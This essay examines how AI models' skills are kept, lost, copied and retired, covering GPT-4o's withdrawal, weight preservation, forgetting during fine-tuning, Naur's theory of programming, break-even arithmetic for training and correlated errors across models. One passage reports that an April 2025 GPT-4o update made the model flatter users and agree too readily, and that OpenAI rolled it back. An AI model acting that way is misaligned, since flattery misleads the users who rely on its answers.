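The public usually loses a model because its developer stops running it. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and withdrew it from ChatGPT when GPT-5 came out the following year. Some paying users objected that they needed more time to move their work and preferred the older model's warmth, so OpenAI restored it. OpenAI (2026) later announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o again on 13 February. By then, only 0.1 per cent of users were choosing the model on a given day. The company said business customers could use it in their own customised assistants until 3 April.

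Software developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets other programs use a model. OpenAI scheduled the earliest version for shutdown on 23 October 2026 and, according to its list of deprecations, the two later versions for 14 January 2027. The company promises at least six months' notice before shutting down its main models, but the list contains no commitment to keep their weights.

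A customer that has fine-tuned a model on its own records also loses the fine-tuned version, because OpenAI shuts it down together with the model it is based on. According to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026), six of the seventeen entries due to be shut down on 23 October were fine-tuned versions. The customer never had the weights, so it cannot copy them. If it kept its records, it can use them to train a newer model, but after 6 January 2027 OpenAI will no longer accept new fine-tuning jobs, even from active customers.

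OpenAI may sell a developer dedicated computing capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown. Microsoft also serves GPT-4o and supports fine-tuned versions past the normal retirement date (*Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, 2026). But a firm that puts its departing experts' skill into another company's model relies on that company to keep running it. Exact copying protects the firm only if it has the weights file, or a contract that gives it the file when the service ends.

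Companies rarely destroy a model when they withdraw it. Caswell (2026) reports in *Where do old AI models go when they die?* that some models keep running behind the scenes after they leave an app, and that at least one company, Anthropic, keeps its old ones in cold storage. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of every model it uses heavily in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists.

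Anthropic calls this a low-cost step. It finds keeping models available expensive, because the cost rises roughly in proportion to their number, so it retires them quickly. The Claude models that Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists as retired in 2026 had lasted between one and just over two years, judging by the dates in their names. As of late November 2026, the company still hoped to make past models public again "at some point".

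Anthropic has already kept one retired model available. Claude Opus 3 formally retired on 5 January 2026, but paying users of Anthropic's app can still use it, as can developers on request. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company says it isn't committing to do the same for every model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised the original promise to preserve weights as going beyond anything he had seen at other labs, but he also wanted practical ways of using old models. Preservation takes more than a stored file. Opus 3's continued use is better evidence of preservation than any promise, because somebody would notice if the model stopped working.

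### Deleting one

A developer may also have reason to destroy a model, for example if it could help someone build a biological weapon and any stored copy could be stolen. Regulators sometimes require deletion. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, to delete the face-recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. The next year the diet company WW had to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission.

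An order like that also covers the backups, so it can remove a skill from a company completely. A judge can forbid an engineer to use a former employer's secrets but cannot make her forget them. Nobody can take back a model such as Qwen3-235B, because its weights are already on other people's computers. That makes publishing the weights probably the best protection against accidental loss, but it is also the worst policy for a dangerous model.

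### Training over an old skill

Fine-tuning can accidentally damage a skill because the same weights serve many purposes. For example, a model with a single weight *w* might have an error of (*w* − 1)² on an old task and (*w* − 3)² on a new one. After learning the old task, it has *w* = 1 and an old-task error of 0. Training on the new task alone then moves *w* to 3 and raises the old-task error to 4, because the loss no longer includes the old task.

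Training on both tasks would settle at *w* = 2, with an error of 1 on each. A real model has billions of weights and can often do much better on both tasks, but only if its training still includes the old task or something like it. A developer who has lost the old examples may not be able to protect the skill, or even notice that it is gone.

How much a model forgets also depends on how it is trained. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal taught models new tasks either by having them imitate correct answers or by rewarding good answers they produced themselves. The models did about equally well on the new tasks, but those trained with rewards kept more of their earlier abilities. Forgetting increased as a model's answers to the new task moved further from the original model's.

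OpenAI had a public failure of this kind in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company concluded that new training signals, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened an existing signal that had limited the flattery. Within days it restored the previous version, whereas a surgeon who has picked up a bad habit has no exact copy of her earlier skill to restore.

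A developer that goes back to an earlier checkpoint does without whatever the later one had learned. The developer can instead keep both and use each for the tasks it does better, as long as it has tested them well enough to know which tasks those are.

### When the work changes

A model can become less useful even if its weights stay the same. If 2 per cent of a trade's practices change each year, about 82 per cent of what a frozen model learned still applies after ten years, and about 55 per cent after thirty. David and Brachet warned that this kind of obsolescence could be mistaken for forgetting, and the two do look the same when only results are measured.

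Someone who has forgotten a method needs to relearn it, whereas an outdated model needs information it never had. People pick up much of this information by staying at work, but current models do not, because they lack continual learning. A customer may also want the old skill. A navy with forty-year-old submarines needs people who know how things were done forty years ago, and an unchanged model is better for that job than an updated one.

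### What Naur's programmers knew

Computer programs had this problem long before neural networks were common. A program is text that anyone can copy perfectly, but its users keep asking for changes. In *Programming as Theory Building*, the computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) argued that the ability to change a program well is in the heads of the people who wrote it.

In his main example, a team he called A had written a compiler for a programming language. Team B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on another computer, and got the full text of the program, extensive notes on its design, and personal advice from A. B's members were motivated and had read the documents. Yet in several important cases they proposed additions that would have ruined the design, even though the program already had facilities that would have worked and the notes discussed them at length. Members of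 A saw this at once and suggested simple alternatives.

Later, other programmers took over B's compiler without A's help. About ten years after that, someone from A learned that the original structure was still visible but covered by so many unrelated additions that it was no longer useful.

Naur called team A's knowledge a "theory", a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Besides being able to work on a program, a programmer who has its theory can explain how each part relates to the activity in the world that it supports, justify why the part is as it is, and see how to meet a new demand. The last ability depends on noticing that the new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur thought rules could not capture such resemblances, just as they could not capture the resemblance between two faces. Some of this knowledge is what Collins calls relational, because team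 A could put it into words once team B had made a particular proposal.

In Naur's view, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. It may still produce useful results for years, and its death becomes apparent only when someone asks for a change that no one can make intelligently. New programmers can keep the program alive by working closely with the old ones, but Naur called it "strictly impossible" to recover the theory from documents alone.

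A few lines later he softens that claim, calling revival costly and likely to yield a somewhat different theory, which is more believable. He advises a new team to throw the old text away and solve the problem afresh. His evidence is also thin. He had two cases, from his own experience or from people close to the work, and in the compiler case A was judging what others had done to its own design. The later programmers may have lacked time or skill. Still, the case shows that B needed A even with a complete text and excellent notes.

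### Does a model die in the same way?

By Naur's tests, nobody has the theory of a model's weights even on the day the model is released, because nobody can say what most of the numbers are for. Its engineers do understand the training. They know which data helped and which they threw out, which runs failed, and which warning signs mattered. A checkpoint contains the result of these decisions but not the reasons for them.

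In October 2026 BlueBeba, an admirer of GPT-4o, proposed that OpenAI release the retired model's weights for archiving, without the training data, internal tools or methods. According to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, he compared this to keeping the finished dish without asking for the recipe. The weights would be enough for someone who wanted to go on talking to GPT-4o, but making another model like it would require the data, tools and methods, and probably the people who built it.

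But losing the original team does less harm to a model than to Naur's compiler. Team B had to understand the compiler's structure to extend it well. An outsider with a model's weights can change its behaviour by training it on examples, without knowing how the weights work. Thinking Machines did this in its maths experiment, starting from weights Alibaba had published. The risk, as with team B, is that a change does what was asked but damages something else. People who know how the model was trained know better where to look for the damage.

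An AI model that could explain a program, justify its design and extend it without spoiling it would pass Naur's three tests for having a theory of the program, although he assumed that only people could have one. An organisation could then store the program's maintainer along with the program, and team A would never have to break up. Current models may or may not do this well enough for large programs, and any such model would need updating as computers and programming languages changed.

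Naur's prediction is hard to test directly on models, because few have stayed in service long after the people who trained them moved on. Anthropic retires most of its models soon enough that the staff who made them could still work there.

### Could a lab make the same model twice?

If every copy of a model were lost, its developer could repeat the training but would probably not get the same model. Training normally starts from random weights and uses the examples in a random order. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues repeatedly trained models by the same procedure, changing little except the random starting point. The models did equally well on standard tests but differed on harder ones, such as reading medical images from a type of camera not in the training data.

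A developer could record the random choices and repeat them, but rounding would still make an exact repeat difficult, because rounding errors depend on the order in which numbers are added. Thinking Machines notes that one common training operation, unlike those used to run a finished model, often adds numbers in whatever order the chip's processors finish. To repeat a run exactly, a developer would need to have planned for it and to use the same software and probably the same chips.

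There seems to be no published case of a lab that lost a model's weights, repeated its own training recipe and failed to get the behaviour back. Labs that keep the weights have no need to try. The closest case is OpenAI's attempt to give later models the qualities people had liked in GPT-4o. OpenAI said that complaints about GPT-4o's first withdrawal had directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it gave these improvements as one reason for retiring GPT-4o. Eight months after the retirement, users were still asking for the old model back. One of them, BlueBeba, said that a model's ability to understand people as they spoke was worth far more than its performance on tests.

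This is weak evidence that OpenAI couldn't reproduce GPT-4o's manner. After the trouble over the model's flattery, OpenAI had good reason not to copy everything its admirers enjoyed. People who campaign for a model for months are also unlikely to accept a substitute, however close. A fair test would have them talk to both models without knowing which was which. Anthropic describes each Claude model as having a "unique character", and it kept the original Opus 3 running to preserve that model's character.

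### Which losses can be undone?

Most of the ways to lose a model's skill have a human counterpart, but the chances of recovery are often quite different.

| What happens to the model | Closest human case | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Serving software fails | A skilled crew has faulty equipment | Repair the software |
| The developer stops running it | An expert retires but is still alive | Run the stored copy, if its owner agrees |
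| Fine-tuning damages a skill | An expert gets out of practice or learns bad habits | Restore an earlier checkpoint |
| The work changes | Training becomes obsolete | Train on new examples |
| Every copy is deleted | The last expert dies | Train a new model, which will differ |
| Its engineers disperse | A design team disperses | Rebuild their know-how slowly |

The skill is lost for good only if every copy is deleted, which usually takes a decision or at least serious neglect. In the first three rows, a stored copy or the repaired software restores the whole skill at once, which no training course can do for people. A retired expert loses some of her skill each year, whereas Opus 3 will be the same in 2040 if Anthropic still has the file and can run it.

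Those two conditions can fail together without anyone noticing. A company that has stopped using a model has no reason to look at the file, and the engineers who knew how to serve the model move to other jobs. Ten years later the file may still match its checksum, but nobody has a working version of the software. Naur would expect this kind of trouble from the last row of the table, because people hold the knowledge of how to run and adapt the model, and it gets lost the way other human expertise does.

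Starting each stored model once a year and asking it the same questions would reveal the problem while somebody could still fix it. The test would take a few hours of computing and keep at least one person in practice, just as the carpenters at Ise stay in practice by rebuilding a shrine that is still standing.

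## How much is gained when a skill never has to be taught again?

When an expert leaves, somebody has to teach the skill to a successor. A model that still runs needs no successor, so its owner avoids that teaching for as long as the skill is useful. Geoffrey Hinton, Dwarkesh Patel and others expect digital minds to have a very large advantage over people, partly for this reason. But their arguments combine retention with duplication (using the skill in many places) and sharing (pooling what the copies learn), and duplication and sharing may account for most of the gain.

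### Knowledge that dies with its hardware

Hinton contrasts "immortal" computers with "mortal" ones. A digital computer is immortal in the sense that any other machine of the right kind can run the same model. This immortality is expensive because manufacturers have to make the chips very precisely and the chips use a lot of energy. An analog computer could use far less energy by exploiting the quirks of its own circuits. But whatever it learned would work only on those circuits and would die with them, as a person's knowledge dies with the brain.

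A mortal computer can still pass on its skill if a newer one is trained to mimic its outputs, but Hinton calls this slow and painful. As a rough calculation, a word from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most about 16 bits of information, so a teacher would need at least 500 billion words to convey the eight trillion bits in a trillion one-byte weights. A student doesn't need every bit, since many weights matter little, but copying the whole file takes only minutes.

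In *Hinton*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, a blogger called the gears to ascension doubts that analog hardware would be so hard to copy. Engineers might scan the old chip to transfer most of what it had learned, then have the new chip mimic the old one to correct the remaining errors. This inexact copy might be good enough.

Hinton's claim that chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person depends on duplication and sharing rather than immortality. A single immortal chatbot would need a thousand years to gain the experience that a thousand copies gain in one year. Averaging what the copies learn works because each weight has the same role in every copy, whereas no neuron in one person's brain corresponds exactly to a neuron in another's. Immortality matters here mainly because it keeps the pooled learning from being lost.

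### Copying the best worker

*What fully automated firms will look like* (Patel, 2025) imagines companies staffed entirely by AI systems that can do almost anything a person can. Google could run a million equivalents of its best engineers, "with all their skills, judgment, and tacit knowledge intact". It could also copy a whole team that had worked well together, preserving shared habits that no member could take to a new team. Patel was only 25 per cent sure that such firms would work roughly this way.

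Most of the gain in this scenario comes from duplication. If Google's best engineer never retired or forgot anything, Google would still have only one of her, and would save the cost of one replacement per career. A million copies of her would transform the company, even if it had to replace them all after a few years.

Patel also expects the copies to share what they learn through a central model that absorbs it. He also complains that people spend years or even decades learning what others already know. He suspects this is why top achievers in many fields are getting older, since each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. Retention and duplication together avoid this delay, because a copied model starts work with that training already done.

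In *Transformative AI and Firms*, Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs call what a model can do but cannot explain "machine-tacit knowledge", and note that copying the weights transfers it between machines. They argue that this changes talent from a scarce, expensive resource for employers into one with a high fixed cost and almost no cost per copy. Software and films have similar costs, and they are profitable only if enough people use them.

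### Why companies do not evolve

Companies differ greatly in efficiency, and bad ones go bankrupt. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern Branwen, an independent writer whom Patel quotes, asks why the best company of fifty years ago has not cloned itself and taken over every industry. Branwen answers that companies cannot replicate themselves. A division spun off from a large company may be nothing like its parent, because companies consist of people, who cannot be copied.

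Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, had made a similar argument in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), using an equation from evolutionary biology named after George Price. In its simplest form it is

Δ*z* = Cov(*w*, *z*)

Here *z* is some characteristic, Δ*z* is the change in its average from one generation to the next, and *w* is an individual's number of offspring divided by the average number. The covariance, Cov, is large when individuals with more of the characteristic have many more offspring.

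Suppose half of all companies score 10 for efficiency and half score 20. Each low scorer founds one new company and each high scorer founds three, so *w* is 0.5 for low scorers and 1.5 for high scorers. The covariance between *w* and efficiency is 2.5. If every new company is exactly like its parent, average efficiency rises from 15 to 17.5.

This version of the equation assumes that offspring match their parents. If they keep only a fraction *h* of their parents' distance from the average, the change is *h* × Cov(*w*, *z*). When *h* is a quarter, the average rises by about 0.6 instead of 2.5, and unless selection continues, the gain shrinks to about 0.01 three generations later. Yudkowsky argues that selection cannot build anything complicated out of gains that fade so quickly.

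Heredity in this equation corresponds to *ρ*, the share of a workshop's skill that survives a handover. Yudkowsky gives DNA's error rate as about one per 100 million bases per generation, which would leave 99 per cent of the bases unchanged after a million generations. He also calculates that a gene with a 3 per cent advantage takes 768 generations to spread. A line of companies that kept 95 per cent of an advantage at each handover would have practically none of it left after 768 handovers.

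Retention is essential to this argument, but evolution also needs offspring, which duplication provides, and variation. Yudkowsky discusses a proposal to encrypt the instructions of tiny self-copying machines so that changing a single bit would scramble them all. Such machines would copy themselves perfectly or not at all, so they would hardly evolve. In Henrich's model of imitation, learners who copy exactly likewise stop improving once they have all copied the best learner.

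An AI company could supply the variation by deliberately altering some of its copies, but it would need a better test of them than bankruptcy, which, as Branwen points out, gives a company one bit of information about billions of decisions. Yudkowsky thinks most of a company's complexity comes from human intelligence rather than selection. An AI company would probably also improve more by design than by letting its worse versions fail.

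Teaching may work better than the comparison with human companies suggests. Branwen notes that teachers have become better at passing on some skills. High schools now teach calculus, which only the most skilled mathematicians once learned, and chess grandmasters have become steadily younger. Companies can also adopt each other's ideas without having offspring, but they don't do this well, or large differences in efficiency between them would not last as long as they do.

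### When does learning once pay?

Neural networks need far more examples than people do to learn a skill, but a common reply is that a machine has to learn it only once. Whether this makes up for the extra examples depends on how many workers the machine replaces and how long its training stays useful.

As an illustration, suppose training a machine costs *m* times as much as training a person. People need replacing every *H* years, and the machine needs training again from scratch every *M* years. Each year, keeping *N* people in post then costs *N*/*H*, counted in units of one person's training, and keeping the machine up to date costs *m*/*M*. The two are equal when

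*N* = *m* × *H*/*M*

If *m* is 1,000 and *H* is 25 years, the machine breaks even at the following numbers of workers.

| How often the machine must learn the skill from scratch | Workers needed to break even |
|---|---|
| Every year | 25,000 |
| Every 5 years | 5,000 |
| Every 25 years | 1,000 |
| Every 100 years | 250 |

The figure of 1,000 workers in the third row comes entirely from duplication, because the machine's training there lasts exactly as long as a human career. Without duplication, perfect retention would be worth very little. An owner would have to train a separate machine for every post, at 1,000 units each, and even a machine that never forgot would take 25,000 years to make up for its training.

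Even a machine that anyone can copy may not be worth training if it retains its skill poorly, as the first row shows. That row assumes that people keep up with their trade at no extra cost while they work. If they too had to relearn everything each year, the machine would still break even at 1,000 workers. A machine may also need only a partial update each year. Over 25 years, it breaks even at 1,480 workers if each update costs 2 per cent of the original training, and at 3,400 workers if each costs 10 per cent.

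When a job is common and changes slowly, learning it only once can therefore make up for learning it very slowly. The company in Brynjolfsson's study of customer support had 5,172 agents, enough for a model retrained from scratch about every five years to break even. The United States had around 60 fully experienced weapons designers in the late 1980s, so a model that did only their job would have to last more than 400 years between trainings to break even. But one model can do many jobs, and a hundred trades of that size would have 6,000 workers in total.

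The factor of 1,000 is a guess. A large model trains on about 1,000 times as much text as a person reads in a lifetime, or more, but each word costs far less for a machine to process than for a person to read, so the difference in cost could be much smaller. The calculation also leaves out wages and the cost of running the machine, which may well matter more to an employer than the cost of training.

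Adding workers does not help if the examples do not exist. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that they do not exist for most work. Programmers leave behind code, but people in most other jobs leave only descriptions and advice. He compares training on these to teaching a chess program with commentary instead of games. He thinks AI companies will have to put models to work throughout the economy to get the missing practice, however efficiently the models learn. Spreading the cost of training over a million copies makes that practice cheaper per copy, but someone still has to provide it the first time.

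### When the trade changes

Perfect retention is of little use if the skill soon goes out of date. Suppose a tenth of a trade's practices change every year. After ten years, 35 per cent of the skill in a model that is never updated still applies. For a person who forgot 1 per cent a year and learned nothing new, the figure would be 32 per cent, so perfect retention adds only three percentage points. Someone who kept up with the trade would have far more current skill than either.

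If a trade changes by 1 per cent a year and people who do not practise forget 10 per cent a year, then after ten years a frozen model still has 90 per cent of the skill the trade then requires, while a person who has not practised has 32 per cent. Exact retention therefore helps most in old, slow-changing crafts and in work that people rarely practise. But these trades often have the fewest workers to share the cost and the fewest records to learn from.

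According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training by reward, and Khurram Javed hold that the world is so much more complex than any model that a model's approximations always need updating. On this view, a frozen model would fall behind even in a trade where little changes, because it would keep encountering situations that its training had simplified away. Sutton and Javed have long experience with this argument, but also an interest in it, because they have founded a company to build systems that learn continuously.

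How often a copied skill needs updating varies by job. An engineer who wants to make an old part exactly as before needs no updates. A tax adviser needs them every year, but most are new written rules, which a model can read without further training.

### Learning on the job

In June 2025, a few months after his essay on automated firms, Patel qualified the picture it gave. He complained in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025) that models do not improve with practice as employees do, so "you're stuck with the abilities you get out of the box". He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get models to help produce his podcast. They could pick up his taste partway through a session, but they lost it when the session ended.

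Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong. Nobody would learn this way, because the notes contain only what the teacher could put into words. He had a similar problem with a coding tool that summarised its sessions to save space. It sometimes undid an improvement he had worked hard on with it, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

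The exact copy he described earlier would therefore keep what the model learned in training but nothing learned on the job. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, accepted that for common tools such as web browsers, it is more efficient to build a skill into a model once than to have the model learn it again at every company. He did not accept this for most of what a job requires. At a dinner he described, a biologist said that her work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that developers could easily train a model to do that. But each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, and nobody would pay to train a model for every small task in every laboratory.

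In break-even terms, Patel is saying that many skills have too few users to spread the cost of training very far. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took a more cheerful view in *dwarkesh patel on continual learning*, writing that once he works out how to make AI do something, "that's it, it's done". This is true of a task that stays the same, and somebody with a hundred such tasks can gain a great deal from working out each of them once. It is less true of work where new cases differ unexpectedly from earlier ones.

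Researchers disagree about how soon models will learn at work. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel about the problem, while Amodei was more hopeful. In December 2025 Patel thought human-level learning on the job might be five to ten years away. By November 2026 he expected superintelligence by 2030, but his *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) still maintains that models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive.

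Developers have made some progress in continually updating models. Patel discussed the subject with three researchers in September 2026 in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. *我们距离RSI还有多远*, 张's account of the discussion in the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn, reports that one of the researchers, Charlie O'Neill, said the maker of the coding tool Cursor tests a new version of its model every five hours and keeps it only if it does better. But after hundreds of small updates for a single customer or task, models trained on examples began to lose older abilities. Training by reward did less damage but also added less knowledge.

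*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, November 2026) describes a model by Jiajun Fan and colleagues that can change its own weights. Fan's team tested it by damaging the model and having it repair the fault, and larger models did better. Downes thinks people may come to see the work as a turning point. But repairing a known fault is easier to check than learning an unfamiliar job, because the repair can be compared with the undamaged model.

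If models learn on the job, they will lose part of what makes them different from people, because exact retention is automatic only while the weights don't change. Each lesson could overwrite something the model learned earlier. Copies that learn in different workplaces also diverge, which makes it harder to average what they learn.

Patel also doubts that sharing will always be as valuable as it sounds. He expects a thousand AI consultants to learn a great deal from their first assignments and the next thousand to learn less. Suppose a problem turns up once in 100,000 working days. One person has about a 6 per cent chance of meeting it in a 25-year career, while a thousand copies would meet it two or three times a year. A million copies would meet it thousands of times but learn little from the later cases. In research, where rare discoveries matter most, the gains might last much longer.

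### The same mistake everywhere

Suppose an inspector has a 1 per cent chance of overlooking a certain kind of crack. Three such inspectors checking the same part independently will all miss the crack one time in a million. Three copies of one inspector may all miss it one time in a hundred, because they have the same blind spots. Their answers can still differ somewhat by chance or because of what they have just read.

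Even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Models' mistakes may therefore overlap more as the models improve.

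In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly correlated. For human forecasters, the figure is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. The models' correlation was about the same when Spiro left out questions whose answers they had probably seen in training.

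This largely destroys the benefit of asking for a second opinion. If *n* forecasters have equally variable errors with a correlation of *r*, averaging their forecasts leaves this share of the variance:

(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*

The share is 47 per cent for three people with a correlation of 0.2, 85 per cent for the three models, and 100 per cent for three copies that always make the same error. It can never fall below the correlation, *r*, so adding more forecasters helps people much more than it helps models.

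Voting does not solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of questions correctly, against 90.5 per cent for the best single model. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but the models that were wrong usually gave the same wrong answer and could outvote those that were right.

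Shared judgement can also do harm when it is not clearly mistaken. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers made unrelated choices, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer picked a language model at random, about 20 per cent got none. If all the employers used one model for the same job description, they would interview the same quarter of applicants, and the other 75 per cent would get no interview. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, who both worked on the study, had argued earlier that applicants could still gain on average, because employers would hire about as many people and those with offers would have more choice.

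Copying makes a known mistake easier to correct. A hospital that discovers a bad habit in a thousand doctors has to retrain all of them, whereas a developer can correct one model and replace every copy. This helps with frequent, visible mistakes, but less with a mistake that nobody notices until it has done serious damage. A profession whose members differ is more likely to include someone who would have caught that mistake earlier. An organisation that relies on copies may therefore do better to keep some people or a very different system as a check, even if each is less accurate than the copies.

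### What turnover clears out

Organisations also keep habits they would be better off losing. Branwen mentions the writer and chemist Primo Levi's phrase "the onion in the varnish". Levi had found a varnish recipe that called for slices of onion in the hot oil, without giving a reason. Varnish makers had used the onion to judge the oil's temperature before they had thermometers, and the instruction stayed in the recipe after it was no longer needed. A newcomer might have asked what the onion was for and stopped using it, but an exact copy of an old varnish maker would have gone on adding it.

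Turnover helps only if people lose bad habits faster than good ones. Suppose a workshop has 100 useful habits and 20 harmful ones, and each handover loses 5 per cent of the useful ones and 30 per cent of the harmful ones. After five handovers, it has about 77 useful habits and three harmful ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much damage the harmful ones did. If handovers lost both kinds at the same rate, the workshop would just know less. Turnover can also fail to remove a bad habit, as with the onion, since several generations of varnish makers must have passed the instruction on.

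Learners can also improve a skill while learning it. Chatterji and colleagues retell the story of Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer at the Japanese company Matsushita. In 1985, the company's home bread machine kept baking unevenly, and comparing X-rays of its dough with a baker's had not helped. Tanaka spent months as an apprentice to a hotel's head baker and noticed how he stretched and twisted the dough. She and the engineers took another year to make the machine reproduce that motion, and later engineers could build on their design. If Matsushita could have copied the baker's skill directly into its machine, it would have had good bread sooner but less reason to find out what made the bread good.

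Models may repeat old human mistakes as well as make new ones. Spiro found that human forecasters before ChatGPT tended to go wrong on the same topics as the models, which suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. The comparison covers only five topics, so the evidence is weak. A stored model would keep such biases even after people had outgrown them.

AI developers already set aside old weights to start fresh. In the September 2026 discussion, Beren Millidge said that a model trained indefinitely eventually stops improving, so developers train a new one from scratch. They then carry forward mostly the data, the methods and the engineers' know-how, and put the old weights into storage. A new model could still pick up bad habits from an older one by training on its answers. According to 张, John Schulman, another of the three researchers, worried that many openly available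 models now write like Claude because their developers trained them on Claude's answers.

A developer can at least go back to the old version of a model if the new one is worse. But a developer that trains from scratch every year to remove bad habits pays as much in the break-even calculation as one whose model forgets everything every year. It needs 25,000 workers to justify the cost.
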